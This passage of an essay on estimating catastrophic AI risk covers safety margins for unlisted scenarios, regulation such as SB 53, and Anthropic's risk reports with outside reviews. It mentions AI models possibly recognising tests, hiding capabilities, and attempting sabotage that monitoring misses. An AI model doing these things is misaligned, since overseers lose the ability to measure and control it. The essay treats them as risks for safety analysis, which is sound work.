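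| Share of the risk that is on the list | Allowance, as a multiple of the listed risk | Total risk per year | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.25 | 1 in 2,000 | Below |
| 50% | 1 | 1 in 1,250 | Below |
| 40% | 1.5 | 1 in 1,000 | Equal |
| 20% | 4 | 1 in 500 | Above |

A developer who wanted to keep an allowance of 4 would have to reduce the listed risk to 1 in 5,000. The NASA researchers' value for new technology under heavy time pressure is 4, and that description fits commercial AI development fairly well. But the value comes from rockets and spacecraft, and there is no particular reason to expect the same ratio for AI.

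Records of AI incidents would provide more direct evidence. Suppose an analyst publishes a list of scenarios, 20 serious incidents follow, and 12 of them match the list. The estimated coverage is 60%, which gives a total of 1 in 1,500 and meets the limit. But the 95% interval for coverage is about 39% to 78%, and at 39% the total is just above the limit. This calculation also treats all incidents alike, although the causes of a catastrophe may differ from those of smaller accidents.

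Comparing two separate searches can also help estimate how many hazards are missing. Suppose one team finds 30 hazards and another finds 25, with 15 in common. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so its 25 may be about half of all the hazards, which makes 50 in total. The teams found 40 between them, so about 10 are missing. If both teams tend to miss the same kinds of hazards, the true number is higher. The method also ignores how much each hazard matters, and one missing hazard could matter more than the other 49.

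In criticality safety, the smallest permitted margin reflects the size of errors that people have found in data and codes. AI developers could start a similar record by publishing how much each newly discovered hazard or failed assumption changed their risk estimate.

Until such records exist, the margin has to rest partly on judgment. Parker and Risbey argue that something can be known about the risk of surprise, and they list five conditions that raise it: a complex system, limited knowledge of it, overconfidence, past surprises and new operating conditions. At least four of these clearly apply to advanced AI, which supports a larger margin but doesn't determine its size.

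The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has made such adjustments, in some cases reporting conclusions as only "likely" (more than 66% probability) when formal studies had put them above 90%. This raised the maximum chance of being wrong from 10% to 34%. Parker and Risbey approve of the adjustment but object that the IPCC's experts should have explained why they stopped at "likely". The size of a margin on an AI risk estimate needs the same kind of explanation, so that people know when to change it.

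### What the law requires and what developers report

Current rules leave these choices largely open. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which supports the EU AI Act, calls on providers of the most advanced models to carry out systemic risk modelling and risk estimation using "state of the art" methods. The code does not define these methods, and Jackson and colleagues report that experts have not agreed on what they are.

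California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers any "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must publish risk assessments and describe how they will reduce such risks. The definition sets a minimum size for the harm but no acceptable probability, and the law does not specify how much to allow for scenarios that a risk estimate leaves out.

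Companies had already written their own safety frameworks, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says these served as a foundation for SB 53, the EU AI Act and New York's RAISE Act. Anthropic's framework requires regular risk reports, and the company published two in 2026. In the February report, Anthropic says it concentrates on a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks.

The August edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), deals with missing scenarios more explicitly. Its section on misalignment, where an AI pursues aims its developers did not intend, describes eight pathways to catastrophic harm and treats harm through other pathways as a separate part of the total, as in R_listed + R_missing. One of its claims is headed "Threat modeling is sufficient". The case for a small missing part is based largely on Anthropic's own search for further pathways. Anthropic also lists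 limitations, including that its models may have stronger covert capabilities, or recognise tests more often, than it believes.

Stating the missing part as its own claim is better than leaving it out, because a reviewer can then dispute it. But the report rates it in words, so a reader cannot tell how large an omission a rating of "low" would allow.

The August report also contains an example of a failed assumption. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are automatic filters, to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters were off for these chats from May 2025 to April 2026. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic had not noticed this earlier and retroactively revised its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons,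 though the new rating was no higher than "low". A distribution for how often the filters miss a dangerous request would not have covered this error, because it assumes the filters are running.

Outside reviewers have already disputed some ratings. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was very low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the August report, was based only on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expect the terms of future reviews to be different. Reviewers who see only the report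 can test its argument, but they could hardly discover that a filter was off unless it was disclosed there.

### Whether to use numbers at all

Supporters of quantitative models argue that putting numbers on a risk shows where people disagree. Two reviewers may both call a risk "low" when one means 1 in 200 and the other 1 in 10,000. Suppose they agree that an AI has a 20% chance per year of attempting a certain kind of sabotage and a 5% chance of being able to complete it. One thinks monitoring would miss the attempt 50% of the time, and the other thinks 1%. Multiplying gives yearly risks of 1 in 200 and 1 in 10,000, so the fifty-fold difference comes entirely from their estimates of how often monitoring fails, which the developer can test.

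Some decisions also require numbers. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) stress that a capability score is an input to a risk model, not a measure of risk. It does not give the probability or size of the harm, so a regulator cannot compare it with a limit on either. They found that regulators and companies in the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, financial and submarine sectors combine probabilities with fixed requirements that rule out certain events. Fixed requirements depend less on a complete list of scenarios, but they are hard to guarantee for current AI systems because nobody fully understands how those systems work.

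Critics reply that a precise number can mislead people more than an admission of ignorance. Parker and Risbey describe a decision-maker who will adopt a policy only if some outcome has a probability above 0.65. An expert report gives 0.70, so the policy goes ahead. If the experts' real view was "between 0.6 and 0.8", reporting that range might have led the decision-maker to wait. Parker and Risbey also criticise official British projections for attaching precise probabilities to the change in rainfall on London's wettest summer day in the 2080s, because climate science could not support that precision.

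The danger is greater for AI because evaluators often leave out even ordinary statistical uncertainty. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of bias in hiring software and found that 75% of the results had no estimate of variability. It recommends giving a range of probabilities and a judgment of how strong the underlying knowledge is. For example, an evaluator might report that the chance of an error is between 25% and 50% and that the evidence is weak, which warns the reader that the range itself may be wrong.

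The critics are right about precise figures, but that is not a reason to use words instead of ranges. A rating of "very low" is still an estimate, and it doesn't show how far the estimate could be wrong before the decision would change. A range based on weak evidence can also be too narrow, so Parker and Risbey suggest testing it by imagining that the true value turned out to be somewhat above the top of the range. If the analyst can easily explain how that might happen, the range is too narrow. This test might have led someone reviewing Anthropic's earlier rating for biological weapons to suggest that the filters were not running, which an engineer could then have checked.
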